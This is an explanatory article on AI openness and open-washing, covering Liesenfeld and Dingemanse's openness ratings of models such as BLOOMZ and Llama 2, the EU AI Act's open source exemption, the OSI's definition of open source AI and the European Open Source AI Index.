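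The table's size also became a problem. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld acknowledged that not everyone likes enormous tables, and that people often want something more specific, such as a comparison of two models or advice on which one to use in a classroom. They stopped updating the table and replaced it with the European Open Source AI Index, which visitors can search and filter.

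## Open-washing, the EU AI Act and the European Open Source AI Index

The live table recorded what developers had released, model by model. Two of its makers, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), used that record in an argument about European law. *Rethinking open source generative AI* examined 46 systems that developers advertised as open, 40 for text and 6 for images. They concluded that many were open weight at best, meaning that anyone can download the weights but the developer shares little else. They call it open-washing when a developer claims openness for a model but withholds what others would need to scrutinise it. They contributed equally to the paper, which appeared in June 2024 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in Rio de Janeiro.

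### BLOOMZ and Llama 2 side by side

To demonstrate their method, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared two models whose makers both call them open source, BigScience's BLOOMZ and Meta's Llama 2. They went through 14 features, including these:

| Feature | BLOOMZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Code for training, fine-tuning and running the model | Only scripts for running it |
| Training data of the base model | Detailed documentation | "A new mix of data from publicly available sources" |
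| Instruction data | xP3, a public collection of prompts | Over a million human comparisons, undisclosed |
| Weights | Open to download | Available on request |
| Peer-reviewed papers | Several, including one on the carbon footprint | None known |
| Data sheet | Yes | No |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 for the code, a Responsible AI Licence for the weights | Meta's own licence |

Llama 2 comes closest to BLOOMZ in the openness of its weights, from which an outsider can learn the least. In *Towards meaningful open AI* (2024), an essay for the organisation OpenUK, Liesenfeld points out that a company's claim that its model can pass the bar exam is much less impressive if the training data let the model take the exam "open book". A sceptic can look up which datasets went into BLOOMZ, but can only guess what went into Llama 2, however many questions they ask it.

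The licences also treat machine-written text differently. BLOOMZ users must state that a machine wrote it, while Llama 2 users only have to avoid claiming that a human did, so a website could presumably publish articles written by the model without a label.

Among the 40 text generators, OLMo Instruct (from the research institute AllenAI), BLOOMZ and LLM360's AmberChat came close to full openness. Roughly the bottom third offered weights and little or nothing else. Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral all ranked low.

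Most image generators have no instruction-tuning step, so the researchers replaced the two features for that step with watermarking and prompt filtering. For these they scored documentation, so a developer who does not watermark images can still get full marks by saying so. Only Stable Diffusion was open enough for outsiders to audit its training data, and they found deeply problematic content.

The paper's evidence about what developers withheld is strong, since every score links to public sources, but its evidence about why they withheld it is weaker. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that vague descriptions of training data are "obviously designed to evade legal scrutiny", but a company protecting a trade secret would be just as vague. They also admit that their own checks of training data are fairly superficial. Even the makers of the most open models described their data instead of sharing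 it directly, sometimes because of licensing restrictions.

### Why a licence is not enough

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, eases some duties for makers of open source models. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worked from a February 2024 draft, which exempted makers of openly licensed models from keeping technical documentation on training and testing, and required only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

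That makes the open source label valuable. The label is also easy to get if it depends only on the licence, because a company can put a standard open source licence on the weights and keep everything else secret. The company would then get legal relief for releasing the part of the system that outsiders find hardest to interpret.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compare this to fair trade coffee, which began as a grassroots effort to get farmers better terms. Within a decade, multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé had turned it into a marketing tool, and the standards weakened. They expect the same to happen to "open source" if it depends on a single criterion, because lobbyists will know exactly what to target.

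They propose treating openness as composite, meaning that it has several elements, such as data, code and documentation, and gradient, meaning that each element comes in degrees. "We don't see openness as an all-or-nothing phenomenon," Liesenfeld says in Radboud University's *'Open-washing' generative AI*.

How many text generators in the survey look open depends heavily on the measure. Almost half do if only weights count, but only a handful do if only instruction tuning counts. The paper also explains how to turn the full set of marks into a total score, bands like those on EU energy labels, or a yes or no. Each step discards information, but the authors accept that a regulator may need a cutoff. They predict that companies will want the features that are easiest to release to count the most.

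### What became of the exemption

The final Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, kept the exemption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explthe exemption's terms. Makers of qualifying models need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply documentation to companies that build on the model. If they are based outside the EU, they need not appoint a representative there. In return, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They do not have to publish training data or code, so a company can release an open weight model, keep the data to itself and still claim the exemption, as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared.

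But the exemption is narrower than they describe. It excludes models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations to train. In the Commission's view, a model also doesn't qualify if its maker charges for it, limits it to research, or requires companies with very many users to get a separate licence. Llama 2's licence sets that requirement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so the model would presumably not qualify.

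All makers, whether or not their models are open, must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's reason, similar to an argument in the 2024 paper, is that an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data used".

So the fear came true for permissively licensed models below the risk threshold, but not for the largest models. Even there, the public loses less than the paper implies, because the documentation that open developers may skip would have gone to companies building on the model and, on request, to the EU's AI Office. The law entitles scientists to the same summary of a model's training data whether the model is open or closed.

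A lot therefore depends on how detailed that summary is, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse called "a million dollar question". The Commission has since published a template for it. Makers of existing models have until August 2027 to fill it in, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The rules for AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

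The EU also revised the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes describes delays to some requirements, simpler duties for smaller organisations and wider restrictions on harmful uses such as non-consensual intimate deepfakes. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

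The package appears to have left the open source exemption unchanged. In July, a month after the European Parliament approved the package, Mozilla's co-founder Mitchell Baker (2026) quoted the exemption in its original wording in *Europe and Open Source AI*. She still saw a risk of open-washing. She wants an EU body, perhaps the AI Office, to make sure that systems claiming the exemption meet published criteria.

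### The dispute over a yes-or-no definition

In 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open source software licences, was writing its own definition of open source AI. Dingemanse summarised the paper in a thread on the OSI's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. He questioned whether a binary definition was wise, and warned that one vague about datasets risked being "toothless".

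A reply in the same thread, written from the OSI's side, argued that anyone who formalises degrees of openness is "playing exactly into the hands of the open washers". It said companies had been arguing for 26 years that their nearly open software should count as open, as Microsoft did with its Shared Source Initiative in the early 2000s. In the OSI's view, users either have control over the technology or they do not, so a system that falls slightly short still fails.

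The Open Source Initiative (OSI) approved its definition of open source AI in October 2024. According to the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), developers must provide the weights, the training code and the code that created the dataset. They must also provide the training data or, where they cannot distribute it, enough information to reproduce it. The OSI allows this alternative partly for legal reasons. For example, patients may let developers train a medical model on their records without agreeing to have those records published.

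In its *OFE Statement on the Release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, OpenForum Europe welcomed the definition's refusal to recognise gradients of openness. But Bradley Kuhn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objected that the definition departs from what most software freedom advocates believe. In another forum thread, *What do you think of the Open Source AI Definition?*, an academic argued that developers can comply without sharing their data, which researchers need much more than an open licence.

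Neither the OSI nor the two Radboud researchers would call models like Llama open source, but they disagree about models like BLOOMZ. Its makers documented it thoroughly, but the licence on its weights forbids certain uses, so it presumably fails the OSI's test. The 2024 paper gives such licences full marks. A developer who uses a permissive licence and describes data that it cannot release could pass the OSI's test, but would probably lose points in Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's assessment.

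The OSI has a point that whoever grants a legal exemption must eventually say yes or no, but that decision can depend on several features, as it does in the OSI's own definition. A teacher choosing between two models that both fail would also want to know which one comes closer to passing.

Baker suggests using both approaches for public funding. Projects would have to meet the OSI's definition to get any money, and could get more by doing well under two other schemes, the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework and a standard from the Digital Public Goods Alliance. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had noted in their 2024 paper that the Linux Foundation's framework closely resembles their own.

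### How the index works

On 24 February 2025, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld introduced the European Open Source AI Index as the successor to their table. They compare it to the World Press Freedom Index, which also combines several kinds of evidence into one ranking. Visitors can filter the models, compare them side by side or read guides for particular uses. Since April 2025, the index has also listed each model's performance class (limited, full or latest). Most entries are text models, but the index also covers images, code, video and audio.

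The number of features has grown from 13 in the 2023 survey. The 2024 paper added model cards, in which developers summarise a model's architecture, training and evaluation, and moved licences from documentation to access. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld mention 15 features in their launch text but don't explain what they added, and the index's page about itself still mentions 14. The team uses the same scoring procedure as for the table.

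The European Open Source AI Index is a non-profit resource at Radboud's Centre for Language and Speech Technology. Besides the two founders, the team consists of Ada Lopez, Dick Blankvoort, Nityaa Kalra and Adem Kaya. The team also collects information on licences and EU regulation, which is related to Liesenfeld's current work on technology assessment and on comparing how governments regulate AI.

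The main list in the version of 27 August 2026 has about 120 entries, apparently in order of openness. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, comes first, followed by the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo. Cohere's Command A, xAI's Grok 2 and Proton's Lumo are at the bottom. OpenAI's Whisper, one of the speech recognition systems that Liesenfeld tested in 2023, is 20th, far above the company's text model GPT OSS.

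However, exact ranks mean little. Long stretches of the list are in reverse alphabetical order, including one of 12 models from XVERSE to BitNet, which suggests that the models within each stretch have the same score.

The team also publishes assessments of individual models in the news section of the European Open Source AI Index. In August 2025 it called Proton's Lumo "the least open 'open' AI assistant" and accused the company of setting a record in open-washing. Lumo was still last in the index a year later, and its base model is listed there as undisclosed.

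The team was milder about the Mistral 3 family in December 2025. It welcomed a high-performance European option that helps organisations keep control of their data, but found that the models set no new standard for openness. Its May 2025 article on the German Teuken models concluded that they fell short of their makers' claims. Teuken is nevertheless in the top quarter of the list for openness.

*Nature* profiled the 2024 paper, and in July 2025 the team announced MusGO, an openness index for music models that others built on its framework. It is unclear whether any regulator uses the European index. The team was still updating the database in August 2026, although its latest news article was the one on Mistral.

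### Safety as a reason for secrecy

In his OpenUK essay, Liesenfeld argues that when companies cite safety as a reason to withhold information, it is mostly "a thinly disguised attempt" to obscure harms that AI is already causing, such as spam in search results and misinformation. The 2024 paper adds that secrecy protects companies from the legal risks of disclosing their training data.

He argues that openness can make AI safer, citing LAION's public image dataset, where audits by Abeba Birhane and others led to revisions and retractions.

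The essay gives no evidence about companies' motives, though, and its examples of harm are also arguments against releasing model weights. People can use a downloaded model to produce spam or misinformation, and the developer cannot stop them.

Customers can also misuse a model whose weights are private, but the company can cut off access for anyone it catches, whereas it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

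The danger of misuse is therefore mainly an argument against releasing weights. An attacker needs a model that runs, and gets little from a data sheet or a list of sources. A company that fears misuse could keep its weights private and still document its training data. The AI Act's exemption instead requires developers to publish the weights and lets them skip much of the documentation.

Publishing the data itself can also do harm. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that some datasets need to be assessed privately, such as those that may contain images of child sexual abuse. But they argue that this does not excuse the makers of finished products from full disclosure, especially if they advertise those products as open source.
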